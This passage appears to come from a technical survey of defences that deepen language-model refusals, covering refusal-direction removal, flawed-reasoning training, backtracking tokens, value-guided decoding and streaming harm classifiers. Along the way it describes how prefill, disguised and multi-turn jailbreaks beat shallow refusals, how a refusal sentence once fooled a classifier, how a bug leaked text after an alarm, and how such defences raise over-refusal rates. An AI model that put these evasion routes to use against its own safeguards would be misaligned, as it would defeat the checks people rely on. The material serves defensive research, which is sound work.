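Training on recovery examples nearly eliminated the weakness they target but did much less about the others. In a Mistral model, it raised the success rate of attacks using the code disguise from 77.5% to 92.5%. Data augmentation alone is therefore an incomplete defence, and PRESTO, a defence presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is one attempt to fill this gap.

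The recovery examples themselves did little harm to the Llama model's performance. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.4 to 72.1, and its score for conversation quality on MT-Bench fell from 6.89 to 6.28 out of 10, but ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered both scores by at least as much. The model refused 20.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when trained with recovery examples, compared with 39.5% with refusal training alone.

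DeepRefusal starts from the observation that disguised requests weaken the model's internal refusal signal. To find that signal, Xie and colleagues subtract the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, and select the single direction that best switches refusals on and off. During fine-tuning they remove it from the activity h at randomly chosen places:

h′ = h − r(r · h),

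where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. One random draw decides whether to intervene at a layer, and another decides for each token there. At the preferred setting both draws have a probability of 0.5, so the removal affects about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. The model must learn to write the refusal anyway, sometimes after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer as well.

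The two kinds of practice protected against different attacks. When the researchers left out the harmful openings but still removed the refusal direction, the code disguise succeeded 5.2% of the time and prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time. A model seems to learn to recover mainly from the kinds of failure it meets in training, though removing the refusal direction also helped against disguises that the training never included. This transfer was limited, since the code disguise still worked 73.5% of the time against the Mistral model after DeepRefusal.

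DeepRefusal has worse side effects than training on recovery examples alone. False refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.5%, and to 49.5% when the software removed the direction everywhere. The training data included 500 prompts from the same two collections as the test prompts, and these rates might have been higher without them. General knowledge hardly changed and the GSM8K score fell to 72.4, but the MT-Bench score dropped by almost one point, to 5.94.

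### Starting from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models can also go wrong before the answer begins. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continue from the first 200 words of one another's chains of thought. When the safest model, with 32 billion parameters, continued the least safe model's reasoning, its share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the least safe model continued the safest model's reasoning, its share rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

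RECAP, a training method that first appeared in October 2025, deliberately starts the model's reasoning in the wrong direction. The supplied reasoning works towards helping when the request is harmful, and towards refusing when the request is harmless but resembles a harmful one. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. To score well, the model has to abandon the supplied reasoning in both cases. Using both kinds of request guards against the model learning to refuse whenever it is given an opening.

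Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all the responses do well or all fail. The update covers only the tokens after the supplied opening. Starting from a flawed opening also makes groups with mixed results more common. With an opening valued at 0.28, like the one in the fake-reviews example, only about 7% of groups of eight would have identical scores and so provide no signal.

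Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They supplied 500 words of flawed reasoning for half of the safety-related prompts and none for the mathematics problems. They trained the comparison models on the same prompts with the same algorithm, but without the flawed reasoning. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of safe answers, the fourth a helpfulness score, and the last accuracy.

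| Test | Llama-based 8B: original | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen-based 14B: original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Harmless, suspicious-looking requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
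| Competition mathematics | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

On plain harmful requests, ordinary reinforcement learning already did nearly as well as RECAP. RECAP did better when something steered the model towards the wrong response, including when the request was disguised and no reasoning was supplied. It did not measurably increase false refusals or reduce performance in mathematics. For the Llama-based model, it undid the loss of helpfulness that ordinary training caused, presumably because half of RECAP's harmless prompts trained the model to abandon a refusal. Responses stayed about as long as before.

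The best evidence for the method's central idea comes from an experiment with safe openings. When Peng and colleagues supplied the start of safe reasoning for harmful requests, the Llama-based model ended up less safe than when they supplied none. It could earn the reward by continuing the opening, so it learned little about correcting itself. Supplying unsafe openings for every harmful request gave worse results than supplying them for half, because the model never practised starting its own reasoning. Openings of 700 words gave worse results than openings of 500.

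The correction also worked in harsher tests. When the researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with flawed reasoning, so that the model had to go straight to its answer, the two RECAP models answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for the models without RECAP. When they told the Llama-based model to start over and supplied the flawed reasoning again, for up to three rounds, its rate fell only to 97.4%.

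### Rewarding the reasoning as well

A model can give a safe answer after reasoning that never recognises the harm. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found this often in models trained with RECAP, and proposed a method called SARA that also scores the reasoning. For harmful requests, the reward is

½ × (safety of the reasoning) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (safety of the answer),

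where N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the number before the first "safety-aware" one. A sentence qualifies if it recognises the harm and uses that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. If recognition comes after 5 of 20 sentences, the factor in brackets is 0.75. If no sentence qualifies, the factor is 0. The formula has a loophole, since a model that adds another 20 sentences after recognising the harm raises the factor to 0.875.

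SARA keeps RECAP's flawed openings for half of its training prompts. The table compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, in percent.

| Measure | Original | RECAP | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware reasoning, flawed opening supplied | 53.4 | 57.8 | 75.1 |
| Safe answers, flawed opening supplied | 87.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| Safety-aware reasoning, no opening supplied | 56.6 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
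| Safe answers, no opening supplied | 79.8 | 98.8 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness on difficult harmless requests | 67.6 | 67.0 | 91.2 |
| School mathematics | 85.4 | 86.1 | 86.3 |

SARA made the reasoning safer but the answers slightly less safe. When no opening was supplied, safety-aware reasoning rose by less than two points, while the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. That gain doesn't justify the increase in unsafe answers if the aim is to keep harmful text from users. The large gain in helpfulness would matter more if it had carried over to a 14-billion-parameter model, but there SARA scored 96.8 and RECAP 99.6 on the same test.

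The gain in reasoning also calls for some caution, because the judge that looks for safety-aware sentences in the evaluation also supplies part of SARA's reward, so the measure favours SARA. Zhou and colleagues call any mismatch between reasoning and answer "deceptive", but a model that follows a bad line of thought and then declines hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Kim and Kumar had earlier rewarded harmful reasoning and found that answers became safer after a harmful prefill. Safe reasoning may be useful to people who monitor it, but the evidence doesn't show that safe answers require it.

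### Deleting what the model has written

When a model refuses partway through its answer, the harmful opening stays on the user's screen. Backtracking methods add special tokens to the model's vocabulary, and the surrounding software deletes text when the model generates one.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, introduced a reset token that deletes the response so far. They first trained models to follow an unsafe beginning with the reset token and a safe answer, without training on the unsafe beginning itself. They then used DPO with preference pairs that favoured an unsafe beginning, a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer, and with pairs that favoured a complete safe answer over a safe beginning, a reset and an unsafe answer. The deleted text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model avoid similar content.

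The Llama-3-8B model needed preference training (DPO) to use the reset token often. After imitation alone, it used the token in only 0.2% of responses to a set of harmful prompts, compared with 49.9% after DPO. It then gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model with the same training but no reset token. For a smaller Gemma model, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The Llama model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while the Gemma model's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

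The models reset in half of all responses, but only 5.2% would have been unsafe without resets, so many resets must have followed text that would have led to a safe answer anyway. An unnecessary reset need not cause a false refusal, since the model can still help in its second attempt, but it wastes time. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't discarded. The models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

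Starting over makes sense for a request the model should decline, but not for a long and useful answer with one offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to repair only the offending passage. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the passage exactly, writes a replace token and a better version, and continues. Separate tokens for each safety policy let a developer relax one rule without changing the others, for example to give a medical researcher medical information. When the researchers prefilled responses with harmful text from an existing set of requests, instruction-tuned models continued harmfully 61% to 77% of the time, compared with 5% to 6.3% for the BSAFE models.

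In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) later found that a model trained on BSAFE-style data did much worse than a standard instruction-tuned model on ordinary chat requests, winning only 28.2% of comparisons. They blamed generic, low-quality training answers. Their new data start from good answers and insert a violation, so the right continuation is already known. Training on these data raised the win rate to 49.4%, practically a tie.

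The RLBF method also has a shorter command, in which the model names the type of violation and gives the number of tokens to delete without repeating them. The table shows how the methods differ for the user.

| Method | What the model writes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Two fake reviews, then a refusal | The two reviews and the refusal |
| Reset token | Two fake reviews, a reset token, then a refusal | Only the refusal |
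| BSAFE | A travel guide with an insult, the insult again between special tokens, then a polite version | The guide with the polite version |
| RLBF | A travel guide with an insult, then a command to delete the last 12 tokens | The guide without the insult |

Deleting text keeps users from seeing it only if the software delays showing it. RLBF needs a small buffer, and a user could briefly see a violation longer than the buffer. A reset token requires the software to hold back the whole opening until it is clear that no reset will follow.

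The RLBF model is first trained on 300,000 edited examples, then on its own responses with GRPO. A separate language model checks those responses for violations. Sel and colleagues call it a critic, although it doesn't predict how an unfinished response will score. The rewards are as follows.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no deletion | +1 |
| Violation deleted, with a safe and useful continuation | +1 |
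| Violation deleted, with a poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
| Deletion of harmless text | −0.5 |
| Violation left in place | −1 |

These numbers determine how likely a passage must be to violate the rules before deleting it is the better choice. Suppose the model's corrections succeed 90% of the time, so that deleting a real violation earns an average reward of 0.88. If v is the probability that the passage is a violation, deleting it earns 0.88v − 0.5(1 − v) on average and leaving it earns (1 − v) − v. Deleting is better when v exceeds about 44%. A larger penalty for deleting harmless text would raise this threshold and make the model less likely to retract.

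A response that contains a violation and then deletes it gets the same reward as one that was clean from the start. Training therefore does little to discourage bad openings as long as the model can reliably delete them, and the results suggest that it didn't learn to avoid them. On harmful chat requests, one RLBF model gave harmful answers 1% of the time. When Sel and colleagues blocked its deletion commands, the rate rose to 18%, close to the 22% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but no backtracking. Most of the safety came from deleting harmful text, so users could see that text if the deletion software failed.

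With the edited examples alone, 14% to 17% of answers to the harmful requests were harmful, compared with 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced on its own mistakes. When attackers inserted harmful text in the middle of a response, the rate was about the same for both versions, at 3% to 7%. Using a judge that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98% raised the rate on harmful requests after reinforcement learning only to between 2% and 4%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a point of the originals, but none of those tests measures false refusals.

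### Suppressing harmful text throughout a response

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) tries to deepen alignment without any recovery examples. It uses ordinary DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers but presents the pairs in order of difficulty. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer to the request is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages, each of which gradually adds harder pairs. After each stage, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

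Between positions 20 and 100, the staged method lowers the log-probability of tokens in unsafe answers by an average of 9.0, which divides a token's probability by about 8,000. Standard DPO lowers it by an average of 3.3, a factor of about 27. The table shows the percentage of prefill attacks that succeeded.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
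| Harder pairs join gradually, one fixed reference model | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
| Three stages with new reference models, random order within each | 36.9 | 43.0 | 24.9 |
| Full method | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

Both components helped, and combining them helped most. Part of the deeper suppression probably comes from the changing reference model, since each stage lets the model move further from where it started. But 15% to 29% of prefills still worked. This is consistent with the training, which makes harmful continuations less likely but doesn't train the model to switch from one to a refusal.

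The side effects look small. False refusals stayed at or near zero, and scores for general knowledge and common sense differed from those of standard DPO by about three points at most. However, the main experiments began with models whose safety training had been removed, so the models had few existing refusals for the method to exaggerate. The ordinary releases of the same models already refused most harmful requests, so the method had much less left to improve.

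### Moving the decision later

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still lets a few tokens decide the outcome but changes which tokens they are. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line with its decision, such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The method is meant for attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages, where the model would naturally begin its next reply by complying. The assessment lets the model consider the whole conversation before it commits.

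The decision line also makes the reward simple to compute. Each training conversation is built from a request that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless, so software only has to check whether the decision matches that label and whether a reply follows. In a second version, a separate model judges the final reply, and the decision line has a third option, redirecting the user to something safe. The table gives results for both versions, with MT-Bench scored out of 10 and the other figures in percentages.

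| Measure | Llama: original | Decision reward | Judge reward | Qwen: original | Decision reward | Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five tests | 59.9 | 90.4 | 92.9 | 46.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Safe replies to attacks written by people | 38.0 | 58.5 | 71.1 | 22.3 | 75.2 | 63.1 |
| False refusals, first test | 10.0 | 20.4 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| False refusals, second test | 30.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 15.6 | 56.8 | 42.6 |
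| General ability, average of six tests | 66.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.7 |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 6.20 | 5.86 | 5.21 | 6.08 | 7.36 | 6.96 |

False refusals rose by two thirds or more in every comparison, and in the worst case from 15.6% to 56.8%, so the developers understate the increase when they call over-refusal "somewhat higher". General ability hardly changed, but the six tests used to measure it bypass the chat format, so they wouldn't reveal much about the new behaviour.

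The decision line matters more than the assessment. Removing the decision line but keeping the assessment lowered safety on every test, and against attacks written by people the model did worse than with no defence at all. Removing the assessment instead mainly produced more false refusals. Most of the benefit came from training, since the instructions alone raised the Llama model's average safety only from 59.9% to between 60.5% and 66.3%.

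An attacker who controls the prefix could also supply the decision. The researchers found that overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on which decision they inserted. Training reduced this dependence by making the replies themselves safer, so the model could sometimes still decline after a forced COMPLY decision.

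## Choosing the next token by the predicted outcome

A critic can change what a model writes without changing the model. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the critic estimates the value of each prefix that could result, and software combines the probabilities and values before drawing a token. A developer can enforce a new rule by training a small critic instead of retraining the model, but each response takes more computation.

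### Reweighting the model's probabilities

The standard rule multiplies each token's probability by an exponential function of its value:

new probability of a token ∝ π(token | prefix) × exp( λ × V(prefix + token) ).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the software rescales the products to sum to 1. The number λ, unrelated to the λ in GAE, sets the strength of the guidance, and at λ = 0 the model is unchanged. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) that this rule gives the best trade-off at each token between a higher expected value and a small KL divergence from the unguided model.

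The rule multiplies the odds of one token over another by exp(λ × the difference in their values). In the fake-reviews example, opening with a refusal has a value of 0.98 and beginning to comply has a value of 0.28, a difference of 0.70. With λ = 5, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33, which raises its probability from 60% to 98%. The values of turning back and carrying on also differ by 0.70, so the same factor raises the chance of turning back from 10% to 79%. The guided model therefore turns back after starting to comply much more often, without any training in recovery.

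Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add the two quantities instead:

score(token) = LM(token | prefix) + w × r(prefix + token),

where LM is the model's output for the token, r is a reward model's score and w is a weight. The software scores only the k most likely tokens, then either takes the highest-scoring one or samples among them. If LM is the log-probability, sampling from these scores is the same as exponential reweighting, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show.

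Einbinder and colleagues describe ARGS with plain probabilities. With the example's values for r, software that always takes the highest score abandons the fake reviews once w exceeds 1.1 if it uses plain probabilities, but w must exceed 3.1 if it uses log-probabilities. Even a very unlikely token loses at most one point under plain probabilities, so a large w can more easily force in a word that doesn't fit.

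With a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the text and measured the gain, but GPT-4 also rated the guided response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. As w grew, the reward peaked and then fell, and the responses became less coherent. One weakness is that ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained only on complete responses. Nikulkov found that such models are close to guessing halfway through a response.

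### Filtering tokens with a threshold

Reweighting shifts the probabilities even in responses that would have been safe without it. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, intervenes only when a token would bring the critic's estimate below a threshold c. It draws a token from the model and keeps it if the estimate is at least c. Otherwise it draws more candidates, up to 40 in total in the main experiments, and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

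Apart from that last resort, the result is the model's own distribution with the failing tokens removed:

π_c(token | prefix) = π(token | prefix) / Z if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that never choose a failing token, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

With exact values, filtering cannot lower the expected safety of a response. The current value is the average of the possible next values. If it is at least c, the filter can't lower that average, because it removes only values below c. If the current value is below c, as it may be for a difficult prompt, any token that passes the filter raises it. By induction backwards from the end of the response, the filtered model is at least as safe as the original from every prefix it reaches.

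The table shows the two choices in the fake-reviews example under different thresholds. The fourth column gives the share of acceptable responses in which the filter would have blocked a step. The last column gives a theoretical limit on that share.

| Threshold c | Effect | Chance of an acceptable response | Acceptable responses disturbed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Blocks neither choice | 0.70 | 0% | 11% |
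| 0.25 | May begin to comply, but must turn back | 0.95 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.30 | Must open with a refusal | 0.98 | 16% | 18% |
| 0.50 | Must open with a refusal | 0.98 | 16% | 43% |

A small change in the threshold can therefore decide whether the model refuses late or at once.

### The bound on disturbing safe responses

The limit in the last column comes from a theorem about exact values:

P( filter intervenes | response would have been safe ) ≤ c / (1 − c) × E[ (1 − p) / p ].

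Here p is the unguided model's chance of a safe response to a given prompt, and the average is over the prompts that led to safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the bound is 0.429 × 0.111, or about 4.8%.

The proof follows the ratio

S = P(tokens so far | unsafe ending) / P(tokens so far | safe ending) = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p).

This ratio starts at 1 and, among responses that end safely, its expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity that behaves like this has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a. With p = 0.9, the value can fall below 0.3 only if S exceeds (0.7/0.3) × (0.9/0.1) = 21, which happens in at most 1/21, or 4.8%, of responses that end safely.

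The 4.8% also holds for a mixture of easy and hard prompts if the model is safe 90% of the time overall. This is because prompts with more safe responses count for more in the average, so it equals the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones. However, the bound then allows much more disturbance on the hard prompts than on the easy ones.

If a critic only estimates the values, S no longer has to average 1 and the bound can fail. Einbinder and colleagues restore a limit by calibration. They collect safe responses from the unguided model, record the critic's lowest estimate in each, and set the threshold c so that only a chosen share α of these estimates fall below it. New safe responses then trigger the filter with probability at most α, provided they resemble the calibration set. The limit holds for any critic, but with a poor one the threshold must be low,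 so the filter blocks little harmful text. Calibration also doesn't restore the theorem that filtering can't reduce safety.

### What filtering achieved

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a small critic that reads the model's internal activity. A Llama model labelled responses as safe or unsafe to train the critic and evaluate the results. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. Without the critic's guidance, 84% of the model's responses on this dataset were harmless.

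| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unguided response | No candidate passed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

With this critic, the filter produced no measurable gain in safety at the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, α = 5%. Most of the gain had appeared by the time the limit was loosened to 45%, where the filter changed more than half of all responses. The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge counted refusals of harmful requests as unhelpful.

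In one test, the filter produced harmless responses more often than exponential reweighting on all three datasets (93.5% against 90.5%, 93.5% against 79.5%, and 92.5% against 88.5%). But the reweighting used λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so this doesn't show that filtering is better than strong reweighting. In the more informative comparisons across many settings, the filter's responses stayed closer to the unguided model's than those of the other methods at similar levels of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about the same or somewhat better on two datasets and no better on the third.

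The filter can redirect a response without producing a refusal. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unguided model offered advice on planning a heist. The filtered response began with the same words but went on to give tips on appraising jewellery. The filter also made some safe responses unsafe. When a user asked about making Molotov cocktails, the unguided model declined and suggested other topics, but the filtered response declined and then started to describe the device. Such cases could outweigh the improvements on average if the critic is imperfect, but not if its values are exact.

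### How a critic's errors affect the text

Every error in the critic affects token probabilities under reweighting, but under filtering only errors that move a token across the threshold c do. Einbinder and colleagues show that if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true value and λ is 5, errors can shift up to 24% of the probability at a single token under reweighting. Under filtering, they shift nothing unless some token's true value lies within 0.1 of c. The effect of an error therefore depends on the choice of threshold. In the fake-reviews example, an overestimate of 0.03 would let the compliant opening through at c = 0.30, but at c = 0.50 it would take an overestimate of 0.22.

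Small errors can also build up over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, where a response is good as long as it never contains *c*. The critic overrates any prefix ending in *a* by a fixed percentage. If that percentage were 10%, reweighting directly by the estimates, without the exponential, would make the model choose *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 tokens, the text would contain about 238 too many *a*'s, nearly five times the standard deviation expected from chance. Every response would still be good, but the error would have changed the wording without improving it.

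In a second example, the critic's estimates lag one token behind. All the candidates for the next token then get the same estimate, so reweighting has no effect. One token later, the critic's estimate reflects the bad choice, but a method that only moves forward can't undo it. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore use a procedure that either adds a token or removes the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the critic's estimates. If exact scores are available for finished responses, and the critic's errors stay within a fixed ratio of the true values, this procedure comes as close as desired to the right distribution over finished responses. But the number of steps grows at least with the square of the response's length. The tests covered matching brackets and short programs, not refusals.

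### Predicting safety and helpfulness separately

A single value can't distinguish a harmless but useless response from a harmless and useful one. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method that handles safety and usefulness separately. One model scores parts of the response for harm as the language model writes them, and the software subtracts each score from a fixed safety budget. The critic receives the remaining budget and the language model's internal activity, then predicts whether any budget will be left at the end and how helpful the finished response will be. It is trained on five responses per prompt from the unguided model.

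InferenceGuard chooses among blocks of several tokens, an approach that Mudgal and colleagues also used. It samples a number of possible next blocks and scores each one as follows:

- If the critic gives the budget more than a 50% chance of surviving, the score is the predicted task cost.
- Otherwise, the score is a very large penalty.
- At the end of the response, the actual costs replace the predictions.

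The software keeps the blocks with the lowest scores, continues from each and repeats the process. Because it keeps several partial responses, it can abandon one that has gone wrong. Ji and colleagues found that adding the budget to token-by-token methods didn't help, since the budget had no effect until it ran out, and by then the methods couldn't recover.

On a standard set of safety prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. ARGS could also stay within the budget, but mostly by giving very short, unhelpful answers. Any harm score that adds up over the response carries this risk, because stopping early keeps the total low.

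The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about an ideal version of the method. If exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, any way of responding with a finite expected penalty must have zero probability of exceeding the budget. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learned critic and a limited number of samples will find such a way of responding, and with Alpaca-7B about 9% of responses still exceeded the budget. Ji and colleagues left the study of attempts to get around safety training for future work.

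Chittepu and colleagues instead use a single score, helpfulness minus weighted harm. They use a small sample of prompts to set the weight so that average harm meets a limit. This is simpler, but many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones in the average. The weight corresponds exactly to the limit only for complete responses, and for token-by-token guidance it is a heuristic. Among the methods they tested that leave the model unchanged, choosing the best of several complete responses worked best.

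### Good openings that a critic ranks too low

Even a perfectly accurate critic can steer a model away from the best response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* with an example of two prefixes. Half the time, the unguided model continues the first prefix with a response that scores 6, and otherwise with one that scores −6, so the prefix has a value of 0. It always continues the second with a response that scores 4. The critic correctly ranks the second prefix higher, although only the first can lead to the response that scores 6.

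A companion theorem covers critics trained on the beginnings of preferred and rejected responses. In its example, the opening of the best response wins only one of three comparisons because two worse responses begin the same way. The critic then learns to rank that opening below a rival, based on how often each kind of ending appears in the data.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix's score shouldn't depend on the unguided model at all. Their alternative, FaRMA, trains the score of a prefix to equal the highest score among its possible next tokens:

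score(prefix) = max over next tokens of score(prefix + token).

They prove that, with unlimited training and a flexible enough network, a prefix of the best response always ranks at least as high as any other. FaRMA also scores every possible next token in one pass. On a summarisation task, its average reward was 2.05, compared with 1.15 for the method of Mudgal and colleagues and 0.98 without guidance. FaRMA took 5 minutes and that method took 29. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of taking the maximum, because FaRMA's design and training data also differ.

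For refusals, the theorems matter most when the best response is neither a flat refusal nor plain compliance. Suppose the response to the fake-reviews request could open with "I can help you get more reviews". The best continuation is a message inviting real customers to write reviews, which scores 1, but the unguided model writes it only 30% of the time and otherwise writes fake reviews, which score 0. A flat refusal scores 0.6 because it is safe but unhelpful. A third opening starts writing the fake reviews immediately and has a 2% chance of leading to the message to real customers instead. The table compares three ways to score these openings.

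| Opening | Average over continuations | Exponential average, λ = 5 | Best continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Careful opening | 0.30 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Fake reviews at once | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

An ordinary critic scores the flat refusal higher than the careful opening, and a filter with c = 0.5 would block the careful opening. Yet if reweighting with λ = 5 continued after that opening, it would raise the chance of the good continuation from 30% to over 98%. Guidance of this kind can therefore cause unnecessary refusals even when its critic is accurate, because the critic's estimate assumes the unguided model will finish the response, but the guided model finishes it differently.

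Taking the maximum fixes this ranking but creates a worse safety problem. Almost any harmful opening could still lead to a good ending, so a response that immediately starts writing fake reviews scores as high as the careful opening and higher than a refusal.

The exponential average, (1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × score)], falls between the two. Rohatgi and colleagues show that using it in place of the value makes token-by-token reweighting match the reweighting of complete responses exactly. In the original fake-reviews example, it would raise the share of opening refusals to 84% rather than 98%. The other 16% of responses would begin to comply, but continued guidance would steer roughly 98% of those to an acceptable end. That is safe only if the critic still works well deep into the response, where late refusals happen.

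## Stopping a response while it is being written

Value-filtered decoding steers a response, whereas a streaming classifier leaves the model's choice of tokens alone and can only end the response.

### From a score to a stop

The classifier reads the user's prompt and the response so far. It needs the prompt because an opening such as "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after some requests and harmful after others. After each new token it outputs a probability of harm, which the software compares with a threshold. Once the probability exceeds the threshold, the response normally stays flagged, even if later scores fall below it.

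Many of these classifiers are separate language models with a small scoring layer at the end, much like a PPO critic. Others are small networks that take the internal activity of the model writing the response as input. These need far less computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use them. A separate classifier doesn't have to slow the response down, because it can score one token while the model writes the next. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one graphics processor checks 64 responses at once.

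The application decides what happens after an alarm. It can stop the text mid-sentence, replace the rest with a safe message, or let the response finish and send it to a reviewer. None of these can take back what the user has already read, so some systems check text before showing it. According to *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), SentGuard holds text back in sentence-sized pieces and releases each piece once it passes. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before release. The surrounding software also has to work. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their Constitutional Classifiers, one attack seemed to defeat the system completely, but they then found a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the alarm.

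When a model has written two fake reviews, a late refusal adds a sentence in which the model declines to write more, whereas a stop of this kind leaves the third review unfinished. The refusal depends on the model's own next-token probabilities, so a prefill or a disguised request can prevent it. The stop works without them, even on a model that would never have refused. But it doesn't train the model, so the next response is just as likely to go wrong.

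A model may refuse a request and then fulfill it anyway, so the classifier shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that the response is safe. HaloGuard's developers label such responses unsafe from the point where the harmful content begins. Attackers could evade an earlier version of their classifier by putting one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer.

### Three targets for the same opening word

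Safety datasets usually label whole responses, but a streaming classifier needs a target for every prefix. Developers have set these targets in three main ways. To compare them, suppose a response to the fake-reviews request begins with "I", continues "can help with that. Here are five reviews:" and then gives the reviews. Suppose also that acceptable and unacceptable responses are equally likely to begin with "I", so the word leaves the value at 0.70 and the expected harm at 0.30. The other forecasts come from the values in the earlier example.

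| Response so far | Copied label | Onset label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "I can help with that. Here are five reviews:" | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| The same, with the first fake review | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| The finished response | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Constitutional Classifiers give every prefix the label of the complete response. Wei and colleagues object that this marks harmless beginnings as unsafe. This is true within a single unsafe response, but "I" also begins many acceptable responses, where its target is 0. The prediction with the lowest loss is the average of these targets, as it is for a PPO critic. If the training responses came from the guarded model, the average for "I" would be 0.30, the same as the forecast.

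A copied label is therefore as noisy as a single rollout. At an expected harm of 0.30, its standard deviation is 0.46, compared with 0.11 for the average of 16 rollouts. The average of copied labels also depends on the mix of responses the developers collected. If half of those responses are harmful, a harmless opening that they all share gets a score of 0.5.

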